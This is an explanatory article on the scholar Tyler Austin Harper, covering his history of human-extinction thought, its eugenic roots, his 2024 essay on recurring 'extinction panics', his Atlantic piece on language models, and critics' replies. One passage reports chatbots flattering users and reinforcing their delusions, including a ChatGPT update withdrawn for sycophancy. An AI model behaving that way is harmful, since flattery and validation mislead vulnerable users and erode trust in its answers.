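# Tyler Austin Harper on extinction panics and artificial intelligence

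## Harper's history of human extinction and his criticism of existential-risk research (to 2024)

Tyler Austin Harper is an American literary scholar and journalist who studies the history of the idea that humanity could die out. He trained in comparative literature, taught environmental studies at Bates College in Maine, and now writes for The Atlantic. People who follow the debate about artificial intelligence know him mainly for a New York Times essay of 26 January 2024, which compares today's fear of AI and other catastrophes with similar fears in the 1920s. He criticizes the people and institutions whose work centers on human extinction, and began doing so before ChatGPT existed, but he does not say that AI is safe.

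Harper entered Haverford College expecting to go on to medical or law school, and graduated in 2014. According to Haverford College's *Tyler Harper '14*, he first realized that science fiction could be studied the way scholars study Romantic poetry when he read an Octavia Butler story in an English course. He completed his doctorate at New York University in May 2020 with a dissertation called "The Specter of Extinction: Environmental Nihilism in British Science Fiction (1800–1945)". He joined Bates the same year and taught courses there on climate fiction, ecological disaster and extinction.

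On 5 December 2024, Bates College's *Faculty Archives* (2024) still listed Harper as an assistant professor and a contributing writer for The Atlantic. MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Hires Three Staff Writers*, online by the start of June 2025, reported his move to the magazine's staff, so the move was announced between those dates. He explained his decision in an Atlantic essay, "Why I Quit the Tenure Track", in the summer of 2026. The College Fix's *Professor turned writer-whistleblower exposes rot in modern academia* quotes him calling Bates "deeply, incorrigibly racist". According to Evisions' *HEat Index, Issue 118* (2026), he argues that elite colleges adopted moral language because it cost them less than lowering tuition or hiring tenure-track professors. He is similarly suspicious in his work on extinction, where he looks for what powerful institutions' noble language allows them to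 avoid.

Harper's book, *The Paranoid Animal: Human Extinction Before the Bomb*, was under contract with Princeton University Press in 2024, according to the speaker's biography that the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, posted for its convention that year. It does not seem to have come out as of December 2026, so readers have to piece together its argument from his essays and interviews.

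### From Cuvier to the bomb

Harper's history of human extinction starts with mammoth fossils, according to New Savanna's *Why We Started to Fear Extinction* (2024), a note on his conversation with the linguist John McWhorter. Until the end of the eighteenth century, most European naturalists doubted that a species could vanish. Gaps in creation seemed to reflect badly on the Creator, and an animal missing from Europe might still be living in the interior of Siberia or America. In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the jaws and teeth of fossil elephants with those of living ones and showed that the mammoth was a separate species. Travellers could hardly have overlooked such a large animal if it were still alive, and its extinction implied that humans could, in principle, die out too.

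Harper told Bates College, for a profile it ran when he joined the faculty, that British writers of the early Romantic period imagined "absolute catastrophes that could not be avoided or prevented". Geology encouraged this view, since a leading theory of the day held that sudden, violent upheavals had shaped the Earth. The obvious example is Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills nearly everyone and no medicine or government can stop it. Harper calls the mood of this literature "environmental nihilism", meaning the threat of meaninglessness that comes with seeing that nature is indifferent to whether humans exist. Extinction at this stage was a problem for philosophy and religion, and nobody was making plans to prevent it.

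Harper places the turning point at Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Darwin treated extinction as routine, the result of small changes accumulating over very long periods. That made it boring, as Harper put it in *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, and people can hope to anticipate a boring process and plan against it. Sigmund Freud later described Darwin's theory as a blow to human self-love, but Harper finds that an influential group of Darwin's contemporaries and heirs took nearly the opposite lesson from it. They agreed that humans were animals and could die out like any other, but thought humans were the only animals able to worry about extinction, and so perhaps the only ones able to do something about it. The "paranoid animal" of the book's title refers to this view of humans.

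Darwin's account of extinction as slow and regular was not enough to support that hope, because such a process can still be beyond anyone's control, and Darwin offered no way to escape it. To treat extinction as a risk they could reduce, people also had to believe that they could steer their own evolution. The first organised programme for doing so was eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton launched the movement in 1883 with *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*, and by 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby was declaring that "eugenics is going to save the world". On this reading, eugenics was a central part of early extinction thought because it was the first practical answer to extinction.

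Harper told Bates that after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, people recognised that humans might cause their own extinction. This fits a little awkwardly with his finding that many British intellectuals before the war already thought the human species was the greatest danger to its own survival. The two claims can be reconciled, because the earlier writers feared slow biological decline, while the bomb made it possible to imagine that a decision by a few people could kill everyone in an afternoon.

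The shift from fatalism to risk management was also less tidy than a short summary suggests. Although H. G. Wells had studied Darwinian biology, *The Time Machine* (1895) ends with humanity gone and a dying sun over an empty beach, with no hint that engineering could have helped. Harper's thesis is plausible as a claim about which attitude dominated, but less so as a claim that one replaced the other. In 2020, before he wrote much about AI, he applied it to climate change. He said that faith in geoengineering is a legacy of the same science fiction, and that clinging to a single technical solution is a way to avoid facing climate change as a political crisis.

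### The institutions and their vocabulary

The targets of his later criticism overlap and are easy to confuse. An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of it works on existential risk, and other parts fund malaria nets. The rationalists are the community that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and on the danger of superhuman AI. Many people belong to more than one of these groups, but Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that belonging to one does not commit a person to the whole set. For example, an effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying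 about advanced AI and reject transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves.

Harper dates the modern revival to 1999, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student, published a defence of the "doomsday argument", which uses probabilistic reasoning about how soon the last human will be born. Bostrom later helped found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and his work helped inspire the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Harper also examines who funds this research. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune at Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. Elon Musk gave millions to both and sat on their advisory boards. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had pledged more than $15 million to the Oxford institute.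 Harper concluded that "billionaires are quietly bankrolling existential risk research". The figures support his claim about the funding, though perhaps not the word "quietly".

### The missing word in *X-Risk*

Harper wrote his 2021 essay in response to *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), by the Oxford historian Thomas Moynihan. Moynihan covers much of the same history as Harper but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In his account, the discovery that humanity could die out was a triumph of the Enlightenment. Once thinkers realised that the universe might hold no other minds and that nothing guaranteed human survival, he says, they also realised that they were responsible for securing it. In the summer of 2021, after Richard Branson and Jeff Bezos flew on private rockets, Moynihan had mocked the "space barons" in The Guardian, but Harper thought Moynihan shared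 their optimism about technology.

Harper's main charge was that Moynihan had deliberately avoided the word "eugenics", which "does not appear once in 424 pages", and had used softer words to hide the omission. For example, Moynihan described the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". He also presented Haldane's enthusiasm for ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb, as a forerunner of Shulamith Firestone's radical feminism, without mentioning that Haldane wanted ectogenesis as a eugenic tool.

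Harper then supplied the missing history, most of it from the 1920s and 1930s. In Haldane's *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1923), ectogenesis saves civilisation from collapsing because "the less desirable members of the population" were having more children. Harper does not mention that Haldane gave this passage to an imaginary undergraduate writing 150 years later. That softens the attribution a little, though Haldane hardly disowns the idea in the book as a whole. A year later the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller warned in *Tantalus, or The Future of Man* that the human future "has always been precarious", because nobody could be sure that humanity would use its knowledge to improve rather than ruin itself. Schiller proposed eugenics as the remedy for this danger, which a present-day research institute might describe in the same terms.

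Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern evolutionary theory, asked in a 1926 essay whether eugenics could solve the decay of civilisations, and argued that guided evolution might protect society permanently. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote in 1934 that "man can become the conscious trustee of Evolution". Two years later, he said in the Eugenics Society's annual Galton Lecture that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself". Others were more brutal. In the 1928 Galton Lecture, the doctor Charles John Bond compared poor people he thought biologically feeble to "parasitic cancer cells", and said that people should welcome the extinction of "the degenerate race".

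This is good evidence that prominent British scientists and philosophers publicly discussed the survival of civilisation and of the species in eugenic terms for decades, and that a history of the idea of extinction has a large gap if it leaves this out. The evidence is weaker for two of Harper's other claims. The missing word shows that Moynihan preferred euphemisms, but not that he meant to rehabilitate eugenics, and Harper calls the omission "obviously intentional" without any evidence of intent beyond the text. Several of the writers he cites were also worried about something smaller than extinction. Fisher wrote about the decay of civilisations, and Leonard Huxley, Julian's father, compared Western Europe with declining Rome. They count as early theorists of human extinction only if "extinction" includes the collapse of a civilisation, and Harper would later object when others stretched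 the word "existential" in much the same way.

Harper also needs more argument to link the old eugenics to the new enthusiasm for enhancement. Moynihan does write that humanity's route to maturity "is the path of bioenhancement". But defenders of enhancement usually reply that Bond wanted the state, or the better classes, to decide who could have children, whereas they want individuals to choose. Harper treats the newer term as a rebranding and doesn't address that reply. To support the link, he could have cited Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the Eugenics Society two years later.

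Harper wrote that existential-risk researchers are not villains and that their aims, preventing extinction and leaving a livable world to distant generations, are "laudable". He had once sat on a panel with Moynihan and found him thoughtful and modest. The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, had claimed in an article that Bostrom's philosophy had everything needed for "a genocidal catastrophe"; Harper called the article "rather hyperbolic". He also granted that many early eugenicists meant well, noting that Haldane was a committed anti-imperialist and that Julian Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. He used this concession to show how far astray people with good intentions and scientific training can go. His essay ends with Huxley after the war, telling about 18,000 people at a Madison Square Garden meeting on the nuclear crisis that a few hundred atomic bombs might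 usefully melt the polar ice and give the world a more pleasant climate.

### What the ancestry can and cannot show

Even if Harper is right about the history, it doesn't follow that any particular estimate of risk is wrong. Fisher developed the analysis of variance and much of the rest of modern statistics, and Galton worked out correlation and regression. Medical researchers use these tools every day without adopting either man's eugenic views. Similarly, whether an advanced AI system could escape human control depends on facts about such systems, not on where the people who worry about it got their ideas.

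Harper concludes that nobody can take existential risk seriously without also facing the history of the idea. He fears that "the good of the species" will go on serving as a slogan for elites who want a world "remade in their own image". The history is some evidence for his concern about whose interests the research serves. The eugenicists were well connected and sure that they spoke for humanity, and the humanity they had in mind looked like themselves. If a small circle of wealthy donors again pays for the study of how the species should survive, it is reasonable to ask what they count as survival. AI successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity, has made that question more pressing.

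But people with the same background can favour opposite policies. Brennan makes this point against "TESCREAL", an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a bundle of beliefs running from transhumanism to longtermism. They apply the label to both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Both men assume, among other things, that human minds are not unique and that AI will decide much of the future. Yudkowsky concludes that AI research should stop indefinitely, while Andreessen concludes that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. The same objection applies to Harper's claim that a single conviction unites Moynihan, Bostrom "and even Musk". Someone's ties to this tradition are a poor guide to whether a technology billionaire would welcome their policies, since a billionaire presumably would not welcome a permanent halt to AI research.

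Torres mainly worries that longtermists will sacrifice people alive today for the sake of trillions who might live later. Brennan replies that ordinary concern about climate change also rests on caring for people not yet born, and that large effective altruist funders split their money between present and future causes. Brennan thinks critics and longtermists mostly disagree about facts, and that whether someone puts AI or the climate first depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within thirty years. This seems largely right for AI, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be terrible on any moral theory, including one that gives no weight to future generations.

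Brennan was responding to Torres and Gebru, however, and does not discuss eugenics, which leaves the historical half of Harper's case unanswered. Brennan is closer to Harper on who should have a say. Brennan grants that many people find the future these movements want unappealing, and that the discussion needs more people who did not grow up obsessed with science fiction.

### Musk, longtermism and the word "existential"

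After 2021 Harper began making the argument in journalism, with Musk as his favourite example. He had told Bates in 2020 that academics had a duty to challenge the oversimplifications in news stories about Musk's plan for a colony on Mars as a backup for Earth. On 6 November 2022, ten days after Musk took over Twitter, The Daily Beast published Harper's article "Elon Musk's Secret Obsession Explains Everything He Does". Its subheading describes Musk as a man who thinks he is saving the world, however many missteps he makes. Twelve days later Harper published an article on how Twitter under Musk had spread false news and talk of a third world war after a missile strike in Poland.

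In a 2024 interview with Sean Illing of Vox, Harper made two more general criticisms. One was that "existential risk" need not mean extinction. He is correct by the field's own definition. Brennan, too, counts a greatly curtailed future, such as a dystopia like that of *1984*, as an existential catastrophe. People who overlook this can misread published estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, which is not the same as a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies. Even people who know the field can make this mistake. Brennan writes that Ord gives climate change a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

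The criticism does not apply to everything that people in this field have said in public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They may be wrong about the risk, but the statement they signed uses "extinction" in its literal sense.

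Harper also told Illing that longtermism resembles a secular religion. Torres had said much the same, describing a faith in which believers build heaven for themselves in this world. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that if working together for a better world makes a community religious, then religion is fine. This answers the suggestion that the resemblance is sinister, but not the more serious charge that no evidence could change believers' minds. Predictions about the distant future are open to that charge because nobody alive today will be able to check them. Predictions about AI are much less open to it, since most people who worry about advanced AI expect it well before 2100, as Brennan notes, and many of them will live long enough to find out if they are wrong.

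## The 2024 New York Times essay on extinction panics

Harper brought this history to a much larger readership on 26 January 2024, when The New York Times published his guest essay "The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule". In a Times newsletter sent with the essay, he traced his interest to his childhood. He was born near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where the worst nuclear accident in American history happened in 1979. His grandparents had refused to evacuate, and he was fascinated that they had also refused to be afraid.

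### The argument of the essay

Harper starts from the "polycrisis", a fashionable word for several crises that arrive together and make each other worse. Carmona (2024), in a Spanish summary of the essay, lists the crises Harper has in mind: climate change, Covid-19, AI, falling birth rates, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Harper thinks that sudden changes in science, technology or geopolitics regularly set off short, intense periods of pessimism about humanity's survival, which he calls extinction panics. People in a panic conclude that humanity is bound to destroy itself, which goes further than believing that the dangers are serious.

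A month later Harper discussed the idea with Sean Illing in Vox's *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024), and compared extinction panics with moral panics. In sociology, a moral panic is public alarm that exaggerates a threat which may have some real basis. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, that newspapers had exaggerated. So when Harper calls the fear of AI a panic, he allows that some of the danger may be real. He distinguishes worry, which is thinking AI might cause a catastrophe and wanting to prevent it, from panic, which is being sure the catastrophe is coming and no longer asking what could prevent it.

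Most of Harper's evidence for earlier extinction panics comes from the 1920s. In *Shall we all commit suicide?*, a September 1924 article for Nash's Pall Mall Magazine, Churchill considered whether the next war might exterminate the human race. He imagined pilotless aircraft, chemical and biological weapons, and "a bomb no bigger than an orange" with some secret power. The same year, H. G. Wells predicted that humanity would fail to learn from the Great War, and that more wars, famine and social collapse would follow, ending in extinction or a permanently degraded life. J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people ever learned to use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that could save them from annihilation.

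People also feared machines. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R.* (1920), a play in which artificial workers come to see themselves as superior, hate everything human and wipe humanity out. A year later, the detective novelist R. Austin Freeman warned in *Social Decay and Regeneration* that dependence on new technology was degrading the species and might drive it to extinction. After *R.U.R.* reached Tokyo, the biology professor Makoto Nishimura took its plot seriously enough to build a benevolent robot in response. The large seated figure, finished in 1928, ran on compressed air and could smile and write with a pen.

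Harper treats extinction panics as elite panics, fears that powerful people shape and spread because they are anxious about their own position. In his account, influential people notice that society is changing in ways that may take away their privileges, and they describe the change as the end of the world. Disaster researchers had used "elite panic" differently, for officials who overreact in an emergency because they expect public disorder. The people who spread the panics Harper describes can be on the right or the left. Churchill was returning to the Conservatives when he wrote his article, while Wells and Haldane were men of the left.

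He then argues that pessimism can bring about what it predicts, because people who are certain that nothing will help don't try to prevent the disaster. Harper adds that dystopia can be comfortable, since a person who expects the worst has no duty to act. He told the newsletter's readers that stubborn optimism can also be self-fulfilling, presumably because people who refuse to accept a disaster as fate may prevent it. But he warns against treating either a good or a bad future as certain.

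Harper therefore ends the essay by calling on citizens to press governments to treat AI and the other existential risks as urgent public priorities, with money and international cooperation behind them. His precedent is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which states agreed not to use chemical and biological weapons in war. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use chemical weapons on the battlefield, although many people in the 1920s had expected gas to destroy civilisation.

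### How well the 1920s fit

The hundred-year schedule in the headline doesn't match the panics Harper lists. Besides the 1920s, he names the early nineteenth-century Britain of Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, the nuclear fears of the Cold War, and the 1960s and 1970s, when experts warned of mass famine and a population explosion. The list fits a once-a-century pattern only without the last two. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so the mismatch may not be Harper's fault, though he told the newsletter's readers that the previous moment of dread came "exactly a century ago".

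Public fear of AI has risen and fallen irregularly in recent years. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how people had stopped discussing extinction as they got used to planning birthday parties with AI. Six months later, people were discussing it again after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. This pattern fits Harper's picture of short, intense episodes. It also shows how little the public mood tracks the views of the people closest to the question. Nate Soares, for example, has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and he continued to do so throughout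 this period.

Two of Harper's strongest sources from the 1920s were also less pessimistic than they appear in his essay. Haldane's remark about the atom comes from *Callinicus* (1925), which he subtitled "a defence of chemical warfare". The Spectator's review of the book, *Chemical Warfare* (1925), summarised its thesis as saying that every more effective weapon makes war less inhumane. Haldane also thought atomic weapons were so remote that people would be taking holidays on the moon before anybody worked out how to make them, but the bomb came twenty years later.

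The historian David Freeman (2010) writes in *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question* that Churchill closed his article by stressing the importance of the League of Nations, and that it was the first of a series he wrote in the League's support. League officials reprinted it as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies within two weeks. This circulation is the best sign that the dread of the 1920s reached beyond intellectuals. But it fits poorly with Harper's account of fatalism, because the most widely read text of the panic he describes was an appeal for collective action. Churchill (1932) returned to the subject after the decade ended by including the article in a collection of his magazine pieces.

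An essay in Salon (2023), published a few months before Harper's, tells the history differently. It describes four ruptures in Western thinking about extinction, the first in the mid-nineteenth century and the other three within the past eighty years. None falls in the 1920s, and none is a panic that passed, since each gave people a lasting new understanding of how humanity could die. Both accounts can be true if Harper's describes changes in mood and the Salon essay describes changes in knowledge. Fear of nuclear war, for example, has risen and fallen many times since 1945, while the knowledge of how to build the bomb has remained.

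### What follows for AI

Harper's history supports the claim that educated people have repeatedly felt sure the end was near and were wrong to be sure. Neither that history nor the field's eugenic ancestry shows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which looks for a common pattern in fears of technological doom, leaves each prediction to be judged on its own reasoning.

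Many of the people Harper has in mind are not certain that catastrophe is coming. Axios found estimates of its odds at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Someone who says 10% thinks humanity will probably be fine. By Harper's own definition, that person is worried and not panicking, and already accepts the lesson of the 1920s that certainty of doom is unwarranted. The charge of panic does fit people who are close to certain that advanced AI will kill everyone, but only if they have given up on preventing it. Soares, for one, has not given up, since he campaigns to stop advanced AI from being built.

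Harper's essay seems to have drawn no direct reply from a prominent writer on AI risk. The nearest thing is a 2024 post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, which argues against the "coffeepocalypse" argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. Alexander was answering a thread about coffee and does not name Harper. He points out that people have also worried too little, for example about tobacco and lead in petrol. He says a list of false alarms is useful only if someone first shows that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done this or could.

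The objection defeats the argument of writers who treat past false alarms as a refutation. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* comes close to arguing this way when it compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose forecasts of mass famine failed, and declares both men "utterly, utterly wrong". Harper does not treat past false alarms as a refutation. He needs only the weaker point that one should not be certain. Alexander accepts that a single historical example can support that point, though he thinks it rarely matters because so few people claim certainty. Alexander also admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

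Harper could find a better answer in a comment by one of Alexander's readers on Astral Codex Ten, about the old complaint that young people are getting worse, which people like to trace back to Plato. The reader argues that if nobody can tell an ancient version of the complaint from a modern one, then the young probably haven't been declining all this time, and something in the people complaining stays the same. Harper could similarly argue that Čapek's audience feared a robot uprising before anyone had built a computer. People evidently don't need evidence about machines to have this fear, so we can learn little about machines from the fear alone.

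That is a good reason to discount the public mood, but not arguments that start from how AI systems work. One commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, claims that computer science can establish some things about an unprecedented future that historical trends cannot, such as that relatively simple programs could plan their way to almost any goal. This may be wrong, but the mistake would be in the computer science, and nothing that happened in 1924 would reveal it. Researchers today can also test the systems they worry about, which Čapek could not do with his imagined robots.

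### Survivors and near misses

Harper quotes a line from Jeanette Winterson's novel *The Stone Gods* (2007) that describes history as a record of our survival and not a suicide note. But any history we can read must be a record of survival, because extinction would leave no one to read it. If each of the four earlier panics on Harper's list had come with a one-in-ten chance of human extinction, humanity would still have had about a two-in-three chance of surviving all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Our survival is therefore weak evidence that the danger was small. Even *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that urges readers to dismiss low-confidence, long-range forecasts, treats the fact that humans have never gone extinct as only mildly reassuring.

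Harper could reply that the same people also predicted smaller disasters, which would leave survivors to check the predictions. This is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. The worst famines forecast in the 1960s did not happen, but the second great war that Churchill and Wells feared did, and it killed tens of millions of people.

In the Vox interview, Illing pressed Harper on the point that the pessimists of the 1920s were partly right. Churchill's article holds up particularly well, since within twenty-one years there were pilotless flying bombs over London and an atomic bomb over Hiroshima. The best defence of Harper's position is that these writers were right about the weapons but wrong about humanity's fate, because people found ways to live with the weapons. That seems correct, but "panic" is an odd name for writing that forecast the main dangers of the next two decades better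 than most politicians did. A reader in 1924 who took comfort from earlier false alarms would have made a bad mistake.

The Geneva Protocol raises a similar problem. Harper presents it as an example of what people can do when they act instead of despairing, but the people who negotiated it were responding to the same dread of gas that he counts as part of the panic. Their alarm may have worked, but it is hard to know because the Protocol was only one reason for restraint. It had no means of enforcement, many governments reserved the right to reply in kind, and fear of retaliation probably explains much of the restraint. The Protocol failed where the victims could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used chemical weapons in China.

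Churchill's own conduct shows that alarm does not always lead to action. Three months after his article appeared, he was Chancellor of the Exchequer and argued against Britain taking on League obligations "of an unlimited character". He later defended the League through the 1930s, and David Freeman blames its failure on British and French leaders who would not use it. Governments knew about the danger, and the main obstacle was the expense of the commitments rather than despair. Harper's warning against fatalism does not address that problem.

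### Fatalism and elite panic in 2026

People at AI companies who take extinction seriously have called for government action, which is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people passive. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He still opposes a general pause. These proposals are close to what Harper asked for in 2024.

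Harper can say that these people are worried and not panicking, and by his definitions he would be right. But if anyone who acts is by definition not in a panic, no evidence could count against the claim that panics make people passive. To test the claim, someone would have to find out whether people who think doom is more likely do less about it. The letter doesn't provide that evidence, since an employee who had given up had no reason to sign. Some in the industry also hold another kind of fatalism, the belief that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway and that it had better be us. Harper's warning applies very well to that belief, which leads people to build faster.

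Harper's other claim, that elites create the panic, has become popular with critics of the industry. In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. This differs from Harper's accusation because his elites are sincerely afraid, if partly for themselves, while a salesman doesn't have to believe the pitch. The sales theory doesn't easily explain why a company's head would ask for laws that could block its own training runs, unless he expects them to hurt his rivals more. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspects that motive and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

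The fear is no longer confined to elites, whoever started it. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI". In October, AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The Quinnipiac figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and the uproar over Coxon's resignation that month may have raised it. Still, the status anxiety of a few people does not fully explain a fear that about three in four Americans share.

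Harper's claim is partly about where fear comes from, and some evidence supports that part. Many people learned of the danger from a researcher at a leading lab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to warn their followers about rogue AI. Organised persuasion of this kind doesn't make a warning false, since anti-smoking campaigners did much the same and were right about cigarettes.

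The motive is harder to establish. Some of the people with the most to lose from a change in the social order are not frightened. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page, then worth about $120 billion, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Coxon, by contrast, gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the industry to raise the alarm.

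## Whether language models understand, and what they do to college (2024–2025)

Harper says little about how AI works in his essays on extinction panics, which are about the people who fear it. He turned to the technology in *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, which The Atlantic published on 6 June 2025. The article is about large language models, AI systems that engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

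### Harper's case against "understanding"

Harper starts with what the heads of AI companies say about their products. Sam Altman of OpenAI had praised a new model's "emotional intelligence", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to become smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Harper replies that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", in a passage that Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* reprinted. He calls them "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making statistical guesses about which word comes next, without thinking.

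Harper draws on two books that came out that spring. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes the badly paid workers who had to read traumatic material so that companies could filter it out of their models. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say that readers reflexively imagine a mind behind fluent text, and have to learn to let go of that imagined mind. According to Publishers Weekly, they also argue that AI is often less capable than its promoters suggest, but that companies still use it to undermine workers.

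Harper blames several harms on the public's misunderstanding of language models. One is "ChatGPT-induced psychosis", a phrase from a Rolling Stone article about people who came to believe that their chatbot was a god or that they were prophets. One woman said that ChatGPT had called her partner "spiral starchild" and moved him to tears. Harper also objects to AI therapists, AI dating and the AI friends that Mark Zuckerberg has promised, because friendship means dealing with another person who wants things too. He takes hope from a Pew survey of April 2025, in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults thought AI would be good for the United States. He thinks people may avoid the worst consequences if they learn what the models can and can't do.

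It is not obvious that they would. In a Hacker News discussion of the article, mirrored on frontpage, someone with a master's degree in machine learning admitted to asking a model whether switching it off would hurt it, despite knowing the question was silly. Harper's account of the mechanism also fails to explain the worst of these cases, because guessing the next word does not by itself make a chatbot flatter a man who thinks he is God. Training it to win approval can have that effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later said that an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. jsr6720 comes closer to describing the danger in *AI and the man behind the curtain*, a short note that quotes Harper with approval and warns that these systems learn to reinforce whatever the user already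 feels.

Harper's admiration for Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* is a little surprising after his 2024 essay, in which he asked governments to treat AI as one of several existential risks. Bender and Hanna's answer to whether AI will take over the world is a plain "no", according to the publisher's description of the book. Harper can consistently admire the book and keep his earlier view, since a machine can be dangerous without understanding anything. For the same reason, the claim that models don't understand shouldn't reassure anyone worried about what they might do.

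### How engineers make a language model

Training a language model starts with having it guess how a text continues. In his review *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, James Gleick traces the idea to a 1950 experiment by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon thought that people have a large store of unconscious knowledge about their language. Someone who knows more about a text will guess better how it continues.

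Engineers split a huge quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty for each guess is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training program then slightly changes the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the engineers have a model, called a base model, that can plausibly continue any text.

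A base model is awkward to use because it responds to a question by continuing the text. The next step is instruction tuning, in which engineers train the model further on examples of instructions followed by good responses.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the older version, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In the newer version, a program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. This can add a great deal of ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method alone had raised a base model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

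All these models still write one token at a time. The software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. But after reinforcement learning, the probabilities reflect which answers received high scores and are no longer estimates of how a passage on the internet would continue, so "prediction" is a slightly odd word for what the model does.

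### Piper's rebuttal

The journalist Kelsey Piper replied to Harper early in 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, in The Argument's "Worst Take of the Week" column. She says she would have ignored his article from the previous June, but he kept promoting it as an answer to people who expect AI to transform employment soon. Promoting it that way overstates what the article argues, since it allows that AI may transform the world, perhaps for the better.

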